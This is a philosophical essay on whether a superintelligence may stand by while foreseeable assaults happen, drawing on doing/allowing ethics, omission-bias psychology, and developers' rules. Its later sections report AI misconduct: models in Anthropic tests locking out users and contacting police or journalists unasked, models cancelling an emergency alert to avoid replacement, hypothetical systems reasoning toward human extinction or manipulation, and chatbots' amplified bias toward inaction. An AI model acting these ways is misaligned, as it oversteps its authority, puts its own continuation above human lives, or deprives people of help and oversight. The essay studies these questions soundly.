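Philosophers developed the doctrine of doing and allowing for human beings, who tire easily, own their bodies and have their own lives to lead. A superintelligence may have none of these features, but the people it could harm still own their bodies. Reasons based on the victim may therefore apply to it even when reasons based on the agent do not. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Frances Kamm made a version of this point in 2020 about machines such as self-driving cars. A machine can violate a person's moral status, so a prohibition based on that status arguably binds machines as well as people. Reasons based on the agent's personal point of view might not apply to a machine that has no subjective experience.

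If Kamm is right, the superintelligence in the city may have the constraint without the option. It must not run over a pedestrian to get a patrol car to a stabbing, but it can't justify withholding a warning by saying that sending one would intrude on its life. This would undermine its defence, which depends on the option.

### Can a machine do harm at all?

The weather can kill a person, but it does not infringe her rights. In *The New Trolley Problem* (2023), Woollard asks whether a driverless car is more like a driver or more like the weather. She discusses Talbot, Jenkins and Purves, who put today's machines closer to the weather. They argue that agents act for reasons, that doing so requires something like beliefs or desires, and that these require consciousness, which machines lack, at least for the immediate future. Christian List, by contrast, thinks a driverless car can have beliefs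 and desires in the way a company can, and that people could build one that makes moral judgments and bears responsibility for them.

Woollard doesn't think the protection of victims depends on settling this dispute. In one of her cases, a driverless car is taking a dying passenger to hospital down a road too narrow for it to swerve, and a pedestrian is trapped in front of it. If the car stops, the passenger will die, and if it drives on, it will kill the pedestrian. Woollard thinks the car should have to stop, as a human driver would. The simplest explanation is that the pedestrian's protection against being harmed applies to harm by the car as well.

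The constraint can extend to machines without extending to trees and clouds. A claim against a cloud would either be meaningless or oblige other people to shelter you, but Woollard thinks a claim against a driverless car has neither problem. She also thinks existing concepts may not settle whether such a car is an agent, so people may have to adopt a convention. They already have one for ordinary cars, under which a driver who is too frightened to swerve when her car skids into somebody counts as doing harm, although she made no movement.

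A superintelligence that announces a policy and can argue for it looks much more like an agent than a car does. If we can hold it responsible, Scheffler's argument about responsibility applies to it too. If Talbot, Jenkins and Purves are right and it is not an agent, we can judge the machine itself morally only by how good or bad its effects are. A machine that left 10,000 people a year to be assaulted when it could have warned them would then be a bad machine, as a broken smoke alarm is, even though it only allowed the assaults.

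### The people behind the machine

Talbot, Jenkins and Purves observe that someone who designs a machine to kill a woman seems to do no less wrong than if he killed her himself. It is harder to say who did the harm when nobody wanted it, or who allowed it when the machine does nothing to prevent it.

Quinn thought that a person does harm through an object if he controls it and intends what it does, as with the passenger who lets the train run on. Woollard thinks control and intention together are neither sufficient nor necessary. If a log is rolling towards your enemy and you choose not to stop it with a large stone because you want him hurt, you may behave very badly, but you only allow the harm. The driver who was too frightened to swerve intended nothing, yet she did harm. In Woollard's view, this is because we treat a car as an extension of its driver's body.

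Suppose a company owns the superintelligence and one of its patrol cars runs over a cyclist. Sven Nyholm suggests that if people can adjust a machine's settings and switch it off, we should see it as working under their supervision and hold them responsible, as we do in human hierarchies. The company might then count as running the cyclist over. If the superintelligence instead stays silent during an assault, the company is more like the person watching the log. Even if the company welcomed the assaults because frightened people buy more locks, it would only be allowing them.

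The company would still need an excuse for allowing these harms. Woollard discusses a case of Geoff Keeling's in which a motorcyclist is skidding towards a crowd, and a driverless car could save the crowd only by accelerating into him. Keeling thinks it would be too demanding to require the car to intervene. Woollard leaves open whether killing the motorcyclist would be permissible. If it were, she doubts that requiring it would be too demanding when the car is empty. The programmers have to write instructions for such situations anyway, and telling the car to act needn't take more effort than telling it not to.

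Woollard allows that the programmers or owners might be blamed for an unjust killing, and that it might be technically hard to make the car intervene without causing unwanted behaviour elsewhere. Neither difficulty gives the company much of an excuse. The city could protect it from lawsuits over honest warnings, and the superintelligence can already predict the assaults, which is the hard part. Woollard adds that people have a weaker claim to withhold their other property than their bodies, and that conventions partly determine the terms on which they may own and use that property. On that view, a city could require anyone who runs a superintelligence there to have it warn people who are about to be attacked.

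If an occupied car blocks a crash, it puts its passenger at risk, though she does nothing herself. A human driver in her place would be permitted to refuse the sacrifice. Woollard thinks that a constraint protects the passenger instead, because other people would be exposing her to harm. So the superintelligence might have to send an empty bus to block an attacker's van, but it could not send one full of commuters.

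### If it has interests of its own

According to List, a machine without consciousness can have moral rights only in the way a university can, because giving it rights serves beings who matter for their own sake. Woollard finds this highly plausible, and sees no clear reason why it would serve anyone to give a driverless car rights over its body that conflict with saving lives. In *What, if any, harm can a self-driving car do?*, a short summary of her article, she adds that there is nothing it is like to be a self-driving car or a company.

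A superintelligence might be conscious, though it is hard to know how anyone would tell. If it were, it could have interests and belongings of its own, and Woollard's argument for the option to allow harm would begin to apply. On her view, its processors could not belong to it if everybody else could always claim them. But she requires only that an agent's belongings be mostly for the agent's own use. If preventing every assault in the city took a hundred-thousandth of its capacity, it would keep the other 99.999%, so a duty to prevent them would be compatible with its processors belonging to it.

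We can also imagine a human in the superintelligence's place. Suppose only one woman could prevent the city's 10,000 assaults a year, each with a one-minute phone call. She would have to make about 27 calls a day, which would take less than half an hour, and hardly anyone would excuse her for refusing.

A superintelligence's own interests would matter more if they made preventing harm a real burden. It might be distressed by watching assaults, or resent having to look after a city it never chose. It might then have a good complaint against the company that built it, and a good reason to ask people to take over the work or turn off the cameras, but it would still have no good reason to watch an assault and say nothing.

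### The paralysis argument

If the constraint binds a superintelligence, it may bind it too tightly. This worry underlies Mogensen and MacAskill's (2021) argument that the doctrine, together with an asymmetry between harms and benefits, tells us to be as passive as possible. Rather than recommending passivity, they wanted defenders of the two asymmetries either to change their views or to accept a form of longtermism, which gives great moral weight to effects on people in the far future.

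D'Alessandro (2024) explains the argument in *Deontology and safe artificial intelligence*. Suppose you walk to a shop for milk and press the button at a crossing, which delays six drivers by thirty seconds. They arrive slightly later, which changes when other people do things, and eventually a couple conceives at a slightly different moment and has a different child. You are a partial cause of the existence of this child and her descendants, and therefore of everything they will suffer and do to other people. Some of these effects will probably be grave harms, and the benefits are unlikely to be vastly greater. People would also have suffered if you had stayed at home, but you would only have allowed that suffering.

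Now suppose that your walk eventually leads to three murders that would not otherwise have happened and prevents three others, and that doing a harm counts ten times as much as allowing it. The reason against going out is $3 \times 10 = 30$. The reason against staying in is 3 for the murders you would allow, plus perhaps 0.01 for the milk. You should therefore stay in, and by the same reasoning you should avoid almost any other action that affects the timing of what people do.

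One reply is that such remote effects are not things you do, and Mooney's example of introducing two friends supports it. Unruh's reply works even if the murders count as harms you have done. She holds that doing harm is no harder to justify than allowing it, other things being equal, when the behaviour "does not increase anyone's ex ante risk of suffering harm". A person's ex ante risk is her risk as judged beforehand. When you press the button, you have no idea who will be murdered or saved as a result. If each person's chance of being murdered was 1 in 1,000 before you pressed it, then as far as anyone can tell it is still 1 in 1,000 afterwards. The three murders you cause and the three you prevent therefore count equally, and the only remaining consideration is the milk. Drunk driving is different because it raises the risk to everyone on the road.

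D'Alessandro thinks Unruh's reply is correct, and it does seem correct for human beings. But it may not work for an agent that can see who will be harmed.

| | Reason against acting | Reason against not acting |
|---|---|---|
| Doing harm always counts ten times as much | 30 | 3.01 |
| Unruh's reply, when nobody's prior risk rises | 3 | 3.01 |
| The agent knows which three people will die | 30 | 3.01 |

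### When the agent knows the names

Suppose the superintelligence foresees that keeping a traffic light red for ten seconds longer will make three people miss their buses and be murdered, but will save three others from murder. Unruh's reply then fails, as it did in the case of the commuter who missed her bus, so the constraint against doing harm applies again.

If what counts is the information of the agent who is deciding, the superintelligence's foresight makes its routine work much harder to justify than ours. The superintelligence could answer that the citizens don't have this foresight, so from their point of view nobody's risk has changed. But a doctor who knows that her patient is allergic to penicillin can't defend injecting it by pointing out that the patient thought the risk was small.

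The superintelligence would not need to stop working, however. It could look for a timing that leads nobody into danger, or it could keep the longer red light and warn the three people. The foresight that makes the constraint apply again usually also shows how to satisfy it. But the superintelligence has announced that it will not prevent assaults, a policy that rules out the warnings. It can't easily keep that policy and respect the constraint while it runs the lights.

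The problem is also smaller for effects further in the future. Even a very good forecaster presumably couldn't predict which children will exist in forty years because of a change to a traffic light, or what will happen to them. It would be as ignorant of those effects as the person buying milk, so Unruh's reply applies to it too.

### Following constraints without being safe

D'Alessandro is mainly concerned with AI systems that people have given moral rules. He argues that a powerful system following deontological rules, the kind most defenders of constraints accept, need not be safe, even though these rules look suitable because so many of them forbid harm. "Safe" here means unlikely to harm or endanger people unduly, and above all unlikely to cause a catastrophe such as human extinction.

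He begins with the moderate view that a harm counts for much more than an equal benefit. Suppose an ordinary life contains 100 units of good and 20 of bad, and that harms count ten times as much as benefits. Creating such a life does 200 units of weighted harm for 100 of benefit, so on this view having children is wrong. The philosopher David Benatar defends this conclusion, known as anti-natalism, on slightly different grounds, and he accepts that it would be better if humanity died out.

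An AI system that reached this conclusion might refuse to help anyone create new people. But it might expect people to make it help later, for example by settling other galaxies. Some philosophers hold that one should commit some wrongs now if that is the only way to avoid committing more later. On that view, D'Alessandro writes, painlessly neutralising about $10^{10}$ people to avoid creating $10^{23}$ or more would be an easy choice. If the system also cared whether other people do wrong, it might talk humanity, or just its leaders, out of having children.

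Other kinds of deontology have different problems. Contractualists such as T. M. Scanlon think an act is wrong if principles that nobody could reasonably reject would forbid it. Few people would accept a principle that required their extinction, but the system might decide that anyone who objected was being unreasonable. John Taurek denied that many deaths are a greater harm than one, since nobody suffers all of them. Some philosophers who share this view would choose whom to save by a lottery weighted by the number of people in each group. If the choice were between human extinction and losing half the population, they would give extinction a one-in-three chance. D'Alessandro thinks libertarian theories, which are based on self-ownership, may avoid some of these problems, but he doubts that they offer a simple route to safety.

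Adding an absolute rule against serious harm doesn't solve the problem either. Almost every act has some chance of causing serious harm, so the rule would forbid nearly everything. A rule that allowed acts below some level of risk would still give no guidance when every option exceeded that level, even if a system had to choose between causing a thousand deaths and causing human extinction. D'Alessandro also considers counting harms only twice as heavily as benefits. In the example, the life would then contain 40 units of weighted harm against 100 of benefit, so having children would be permissible. But he worries that the closer harms and benefits come to equal weight, the more the theory resembles consequentialism, which judges acts by their results alone.

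D'Alessandro's examples of violence are less convincing than his example of persuasion. A constraint in the ordinary sense forbids killing people even to prevent more of one's own future wrongs, and he grants that many deontologists understand it this way. He suggests that nonlethally sterilising everybody might still be permissible, but on Quinn's or Woollard's account this would clearly intrude on people's bodies. Persuasion is harder to rule out, because nobody has drawn a clear line between very skilful argument and manipulation. As D'Alessandro points out, people who found that their moral theory favoured extinction would usually doubt the theory, and we can't count on a machine to do the same.

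### Error, authority and power

People may want a superintelligence to hold back for reasons that don't depend on the difference between doing and allowing, such as the risk that it is wrong. D'Alessandro says that before people trusted an AI system's moral judgment, they would have to be confident that they had chosen the right rules, that training had instilled them, that the system applied them correctly, and that it approximated them well when it couldn't apply them directly. If each of these four conditions independently had a 90% chance of being met, the chance of meeting all four would be $0.9^4$, or about 66%. He also stresses that people can usually reverse safety measures, but could not reverse extinction or stop a system that had used a decisive advantage to lock in a terrible future.

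These reasons count strongly against drastic interventions but only weakly against warnings. Suppose the superintelligence forecasts 10,000 assaults a year and is right about 95% of them. Warning the predicted victims would lead 500 people to take a taxi home unnecessarily, while locking up the predicted attackers would imprison as many as 500 people who would have attacked nobody. Failing to warn someone is also irreversible if that person is killed.

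Errors about what is wrong are more dangerous than errors about who will be in an alley at midnight. An AI system that mistakenly thinks having children is wrong does limited damage if it only declines to take part. If it also had a strict duty to prevent other people's grave wrongs, like the one Sterba defends, it would have to work against births by every means it thought permissible. People therefore have good reason to make a powerful machine's duty to prevent wrongs narrower than its duty not to commit them. This seems the best argument for keeping some version of the doctrine for such machines, and it doesn't depend on what prevention costs them. It supports holding back on questions such as abortion or eating meat, where people disagree about what is wrong, but gives much less support for holding back when someone is about to stab a stranger, which almost everyone agrees is wrong.

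Lack of authority is a separate reason. Police officers may detain people because the law gives them that power and courts can review how they use it. Nobody has given the superintelligence this power, so it would be wrong for it to lock a man in his flat even if its forecast were correct. But nobody needs authority to shout a warning in the street. If the citizens voted to keep the superintelligence out of policing altogether, it would have a serious reason to comply, and much of the responsibility for the assaults would pass to them. In the example, though, they have held no such vote. The superintelligence chose the policy by itself, and that choice was a decision about how to police the city.

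The citizens might also reasonably refuse the superintelligence's help. D'Alessandro cites a thought experiment by Bernard Williams in which benevolent and fair-minded aliens conclude that their part of the universe will never improve until humanity is gone. Williams thinks people would be right to resist, out of something like loyalty to their own species. Similarly, citizens might prefer to govern themselves badly rather than have a wiser agent govern them well. That preference gives them a reason to refuse, so the superintelligence should offer its help and respect their answer.

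The concentration of power would be a concern even if the superintelligence never made a mistake and had everyone's permission. An agent that stops every assault in a city also decides, in practice, whether a shove outside a bar, a parent's slap or a scuffle at a demonstration counts as one. Many police officers and judges now make these decisions, and they can overrule one another. The city could limit the danger by publishing a list of the crimes the superintelligence may prevent, having a court review every locked door, and keeping a police force that could manage without the superintelligence.

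Staying silent limits a superintelligence's power much less. While it stands by, it still sees everything and could intervene tomorrow. It could also make exceptions for people it favoured, and the others might never find out. If its power is the problem, the city should take away its access to the cameras and doors, because a policy of standing by leaves that access in place.

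## How do people and present AI systems treat harm by omission?

If the citizens learned that the superintelligence had watched 10,000 assaults in silence, many of them would probably judge it less harshly than if it had committed the assaults itself. Psychologists use the term omission bias for this tendency to judge a harmful omission less harshly than an equally harmful act, even when the agent knows and wants the same things in both cases.

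### A stomach ache before the final

Spranca, Minsk and Baron (1991, *Omission and commission in judgment and choice*) asked 57 students at the University of Pennsylvania to judge John, a club tennis player who will play a famous professional, Ivan, in a final. At dinner the night before, John knows that the house salad dressing contains cayenne pepper and that Ivan is allergic to it. In one ending, John recommends the dressing. In another, Ivan orders it himself and John says nothing, though a warning would have changed Ivan's mind. Ivan gets a stomach ache in both endings.

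The students rated John's morality from 0 (not immoral) to −100 (as immoral as possible in the situation). Thirty-seven of them (65%) rated his silence as less bad than his recommendation, and only one rated it as worse. In another story, a witness to a car accident who wants to protect the guilty driver either lies to the police or tells them nothing. Thirty-nine students (68%) rated her silence as less bad than the lie. Among students who rated act and omission differently, the average gap was 28 points, and gaps ranged from 1 to 70.

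John's silence resembles the superintelligence's more closely than most philosophers' examples do. Warning Ivan would take one sentence, and John would lose only a better chance at a prize he has no right to win this way. But John also wants Ivan to be ill, as Jones wanted his cousin dead in Rachels's bathtub case.

Spranca and colleagues came even closer to that case in an experiment with 36 people, in which John is about to recommend the dressing when Ivan orders it unprompted. Thirty-five participants thought the agent's intention was the same in both endings of this story or of a similar one about the witness. Twelve of the 35 still judged the act worse than the omission, and nobody judged the omission worse, so the other 23 sided with Rachels. The experiment also left out the outcome and asked for the judgments differently, so matching the intentions may not be the only reason fewer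 people drew a distinction.

The students in the first experiment saw all the endings side by side, which might have encouraged them to look for differences. Jamison, Yay and Feldman (2020), in *Action-inaction asymmetries in moral scenarios*, therefore repeated it with 313 Americans online, who each read only one ending of each story. They published their plan before collecting the data. They measured the gap between the two groups by

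$$d = \frac{\text{average rating of the act} - \text{average rating of the omission}}{\text{typical spread of ratings within a group}}$$

For immorality, $d$ was 0.45 in the tennis story and 0.47 in the accident story. If the ratings followed a bell curve, a randomly chosen reader of the act version would give a harsher rating than a randomly chosen reader of the omission version about 63% of the time. The difference is moderate, and the two groups' ratings overlap a great deal.

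Participants also thought the agent intended the harm more when he acted ($d$ was 0.28 and 0.58 in the two stories). Some of the difference in immorality may therefore be a judgment about motive, which the doctrine of doing and allowing doesn't address. The earlier experiment with matched intentions is better evidence on this point, though it was much smaller.

*Action and Inaction in Moral Judgments and Decisions* (2021), a meta-analysis of 49 results from 21 samples, found an average effect of 0.45 for omission bias, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.14 to 0.77. Tests for publication bias, the tendency of journals to publish positive results, had mixed results, although the effect survived most corrections. Omission bias therefore seems real, but it could be anything from slight to fairly large. It was stronger in judgments of morality and blame than in decisions.

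Some people prefer a greater risk of harm by omission to a smaller risk of harm by action. Spranca and colleagues asked 48 people to rate treating and not treating a patient whose infection has a 20% chance of causing brain damage. The treatment would remove that risk but has a 15% chance of causing brain damage itself. In 13% of comparisons, people preferred doing nothing to the safer treatment. When the infection had the 15% risk and the treatment the 20% risk, they preferred treatment in only 2%. One participant acknowledged that treatment had the better odds but said "the blame would be yours" if it went wrong.

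*The omission strategy* proposes that people prefer omissions when they choose because other people judge omissions less harshly. This would explain why a doctor who worries about her reputation might prefer not to act, but it wouldn't give her a good reason to leave the patient at greater risk.

### Which differences people notice

Acts and omissions usually differ in several ways, and Spranca and colleagues tried to vary these separately. In one scenario, a soldier who wants to avoid a difficult mission keeps a radio message from getting through by staying still. In the first ending, the antenna points the wrong way and he leaves it like that. In the second, he is blocking the antenna by standing next to it and doesn't move. Of 27 people, 14 judged the second ending worse. In that ending, the message would have arrived if he had been somewhere else, which suggests that many people use something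 like the test that imagines the agent absent.

Bennett's test fits people's judgments less well. Spranca and colleagues wrote a scenario in which an official wants a friend's prosecution to fail, and varied whether nine of the ten available prosecutors would bungle the case or only one would. Between a fifth and a third of the 27 participants thought this made a moral difference. When 20 other people compared the endings directly, at most one person saw a moral difference in either comparison. Spranca and colleagues had excluded another 12 people, who either saw no moral difference anywhere or gave irrelevant reasons. The result is consistent with Bennett's own view that his distinction has no moral importance, but it makes it less likely that people have that distinction in mind when they say that killing is worse than letting die.

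Causation seemed to matter most. Of the 26 people who showed omission bias in the tennis story and answered clearly, 22 said that John did more to cause the stomach ache by recommending the dressing, and that this justified their ratings. Cushman and Young (2011) likewise conclude that the difference between acts and omissions affects moral judgment mainly through people's beliefs about causes, while the difference between means and side effects affects it through their beliefs about intentions.

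People also know that they distinguish acts from omissions. In *The role of conscious reasoning and intuition in moral judgment*, Cushman, Young and Hauser (2006) found that participants generally cited this distinction when they explained their judgments, but generally did not cite the one between means and side effects. Many people would therefore endorse the doctrine of doing and allowing if asked, while their judgments may fit the doctrine of double effect even though they could not state it.

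Spranca and colleagues think that the appeal to causation is an error. For them, what matters is whether the agent could have changed the outcome by choosing another option, and John could have prevented the stomach ache just by speaking. This is a reasonable view of what John could have avoided, but Quinn and Woollard would say that how someone contributes to a harm also matters, and experiments in which participants rate John could not refute them.

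### Judging first and classifying afterwards

Moral arguments about omissions usually classify conduct as doing or allowing harm before judging it, but people may often judge first. In two experiments, Cushman, Knobe and Sinnott-Armstrong (2008, *Moral appraisals affect doing/allowing judgments*) found that people are more likely to describe behaviour as doing rather than allowing if they think it is morally bad.

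In an end-of-life example described in Ethical Psychology (2022), people saw the illness as the cause of death and the doctor as merely allowing it when the patient wanted to die, but said the doctor had ended the patient's life when the patient wanted to live. They made the same judgments whether the doctor had withheld treatment or given a lethal injection, so they could see even an injection as allowing someone to die.

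Experiments on enabling harm, a possible third category between doing and allowing, show the same influence. In *Doing, Allowing, and Enabling Harm*, Barry, Lindauer and Øverland gave each of 240 people one version of a story in which a cart rolls downhill and injures Tom. John either pushes the cart, fails to put a rock in its way, takes away a rock that would have stopped it, or puts down a rock that keeps Tom from escaping. Participants had to say whether John did harm or allowed it.

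Their answers about the two cases in which John moves a rock fell between their answers about the other two cases. The odds of answering "allowing" (the number of people who gave that answer divided by the number who didn't) were 3.7 times as high when John took the rock away as when he pushed the cart, but only about a ninth as high as when he failed to stop it. As with Sue and her rock, knowledge and cost also mattered. The odds were about seven times as high if John couldn't have known about Tom as if he knew and could easily have left the rock alone.

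Barry and colleagues then offered another 240 people "enabling harm" as a third answer. It was the most common choice when John trapped Tom (53% if John knew, 77% if he couldn't have known) and when he took the rock away (37% and 63%). They conclude that people recognise enabling as a separate category. The evidence is weaker than it looks, because 53% also chose "enabling" when John pushed the cart without knowing that Tom was there, even though philosophers all agree that pushing the cart is doing harm. Some participants may have chosen "enabling" because they felt that John deserved a milder word than "doing".

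In a third experiment, Barry and colleagues asked what John owed Tom in compensation. People treated enabling more like doing harm if John was at fault, and more like allowing harm if he was innocent.

If moral judgments influence these descriptions, citizens who are angry with the superintelligence will tend to say that it harms the victims, while those who admire its restraint will tend to say that it allows other people to harm them. Neither group can use its description as independent evidence that the policy is right or wrong. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Cushman, Knobe and Sinnott-Armstrong don't regard their finding as a special problem for the distinction, since moral judgments also affect how people apply other concepts, such as causation. But anyone who uses the distinction in an argument needs a test for it that doesn't depend on their moral judgment of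 the conduct.

### Is it a bias?

The name "omission bias" implies that people are making a mistake. Spranca and colleagues say they use the word "bias" because they assume, based on arguments by Bennett, Singer and others, that acts and omissions in their cases don't differ morally. Someone who accepts the doctrine of doing and allowing could describe the same results as evidence that most people can see a real moral difference. The ratings fit both descriptions, so they can't show which is right.

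The students' judgments do suggest that many people believe something stronger than the doctrine. Most of the students thought John's silence was less bad than his recommendation would have been. On Quinn's reading, the doctrine doesn't imply this, because John, like Jones, has no justification to offer. A citizen who took the same view of the superintelligence's inaction could not cite the doctrine in its defence.

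Spranca and colleagues also suspect that the distinction is self-serving. If we are responsible only for the harm we do, we needn't worry about all the people we could have helped. The belief might be true even though it is convenient, but a person has some reason to distrust it when it excuses him.

Another challenge comes from an experiment by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, in which participants chose between plans to fight a disease that would otherwise kill 600 people. When told that one plan would certainly save 200 of them, 72% of participants preferred it to a gamble with the same average result. When told that 400 people would die under the same plan, only 22% preferred it. People dislike a loss more than missing an equal gain, and the description affects which of these they see in the outcome. Some philosophers, including Tamara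 Horowitz and Walter Sinnott-Armstrong, suggest that this stronger dislike of losses might explain the intuitions behind the doctrine.

Kamm replies with a case in which everyone stands to lose their life, rather than miss a gain. You are driving five healthy people to hospital for an antivenom, because poisonous snakes are about to overrun the town. You will arrive in time only if you run over a healthy person who is blocking the road. It still seems wrong to run that person over. This is a good reply, since aversion to losses can't explain why we would treat the five and the one differently.

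Colombo takes a position in between, that the distinction between doing and allowing is a useful rule of thumb for finding cases in which somebody is especially responsible for a harm. It is reliable in ordinary cases but less reliable in cases that are unusual or lack detail. If he is right, people's immediate reactions to a superintelligence that foresees every crime and would lose nothing by preventing it are poor evidence about whether it may stand by, because nobody has ever met such an agent. The reasons behind the distinction are a better guide in that case than the feeling that allowing harm is not as bad as doing it.

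### Chatbots that prefer inaction

In 2025 Vanessa Cheung, Maximilian Maier and Falk Lieder reported that some language models had a stronger omission bias than people do. Their paper, *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, compared chatbots, including OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with a representative sample of 285 Americans on 22 dilemmas. The models were more altruistic than the participants in dilemmas that set self-interest against the common good. When a rule conflicted with the option that had better overall results, the models usually favoured inaction, more strongly than people did.

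Two further studies, each with nearly 500 people, found the same bias, the second in everyday dilemmas adapted from Reddit posts. Most of the models, unlike the people, also leaned towards answering "no". A model with this tendency might answer "no" both when someone asks whether to report a colleague and when someone asks whether to keep quiet about him. Its advice depends on the wording, so it has no settled preference for inaction in that case. Researchers who ask only whether to act will therefore mistake some of the leaning towards "no" for omission bias. They can separate the two by asking each question in both forms.

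Cheung and her colleagues compared models before and after fine-tuning, the further training that turns a text predictor into a chatbot. The biases seemed to come from fine-tuning rather than from the text the models were first trained on. One possible explanation, which the comparison doesn't establish, is that companies face more criticism for what a chatbot tells people to do than for what it fails to suggest, and train it accordingly. If so, *The omission strategy* would apply to companies as well as to people. The models in these studies date from 2024, and developers have since changed both the models and the training, so the bias in current systems could be quite different in size.

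Tending to advise inaction is also different from having a policy of allowing harm. The chatbots were advising people and could not prevent any harm themselves. But someone who asks one of them whether to step in may get an answer that most people would consider too passive.

### Asimov's clause

The best-known rule for machines on this subject is the First Law of Robotics, from Isaac Asimov's story *Runaround* (1942). It forbids a robot to injure a human being or, "through inaction, allow a human being to come to harm". The robot can't refuse to help, and it may protect its own existence only when this doesn't conflict with the First Law. The superintelligence would violate the law every time it let an assault happen.

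Asimov's *Little Lost Robot* (1947) also shows problems with both keeping and removing the clause about inaction. Researchers have to work near radiation that is safe for them for short periods, but their robots keep rushing in to rescue them, and the radiation ruins the robots. The manufacturer responds by building some robots without the clause. Susan Calvin, the company's robot psychologist, realizes that such a robot could drop a heavy weight above a man, knowing it was quick enough to catch it. Dropping the weight would not in itself injure him, but the robot could then decide not to catch it. This resembles the weakness in the stepwise baseline, and it is a reason to judge a machine's whole course of conduct and not just its latest step.

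In *The Evitable Conflict* (1950), the clause against allowing harm through inaction is still in place, and machines that manage the world economy have extended it to humanity as a whole. They conclude that people would be worse off without them, so they treat their strict duty to prevent all harm as a reason to take control, and they quietly remove their opponents from positions of influence.

### What developers' rules say

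Companies that build AI systems now publish documents describing how they want those systems to behave. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, gives Claude special responsibility for not causing harm itself, but says the norms of Claude's role should put many limits on intervening to prevent harms it hasn't been asked to address. Similarly, the constitution's absolute prohibitions forbid Claude to help with a biological weapons attack but don't instruct it to do whatever would prevent one. The prohibition holds even if obeying it now would lead to Claude being retrained to break it later. This rules out the reasoning D'Alessandro worries about, in which a system commits a wrong now to avoid committing more in future.

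The constitution accepts that an AI system could in principle be right to report severe misconduct to outsiders without authorisation, after trying everything else. But it tells Claude to basically rule this out for now, because Anthropic doesn't think Claude's judgment is good enough yet, mistakes could be serious, and society has no arrangements for dealing with such reports. Claude can still raise concerns with the people it is working for, or decline to continue.

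OpenAI's Model Spec, in its versions from late 2025, takes a similar position. It tells the assistant not to adopt goals of its own, such as enforcing law or morality (including by whistleblowing). The assistant may refuse to help with something harmful and should point out harms the user may not have intended, but it should not go on to act independently on its moral judgment.

Both documents limit unrequested intervention but still require something like an easy rescue. Claude should by default direct people to emergency services or give them basic safety information when a life is at risk, whatever the business using it has told it. Under the Model Spec, the assistant should try to prevent imminent physical harm it discovers during its work, chiefly by giving the user safety information and encouraging them to get help.

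Systems mostly fulfil these duties through the person they are talking to. The woman on her way home isn't talking to the superintelligence, so the rules don't clearly require it to warn her. But messaging her is about as small a step as telling a user to call an ambulance. Anthropic's reasons for limiting unauthorised reports apply only weakly to a warning, which doesn't publicly accuse anyone. A company could keep the ban on vigilantism and still require its systems to warn people who are about to be attacked.

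### Testing what models do

Tests that Anthropic reported when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 show why developers are cautious. When the model discovered serious wrongdoing by its users, had access to a command line and had been told to take initiative, it frequently took bold action, such as locking users out of systems or emailing journalists and the police. In one example, the wrongdoing was fraud in a drug company's clinical trial. Many people would admire a human employee who tried to prevent such a grave harm. But the testers had invented the fraud, and anybody could use a similar invention to make a model denounce an innocent person.

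Another Anthropic study, published the following month, tested whether models would remove a protection. An executive who planned to replace the model was trapped in a server room with too little oxygen, and an automatic alert, which the model could cancel, was about to call the emergency services. Most of the models tested, which came from several companies, cancelled it in at least some runs. Foot and Quinn would disagree about whether those models did harm or allowed it. Anthropic deliberately made the scenario extreme and left the models few alternatives, so the results are little evidence of how often a system would behave like this in ordinary use.

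Neither test closely resembles the city case. In the drug company test, intervening meant accusing somebody, and in the server room test, the executive's survival threatened the model's own position. A closer test would present the model with a stranger in danger, an easy way to warn her, and no instruction about whether to do so.
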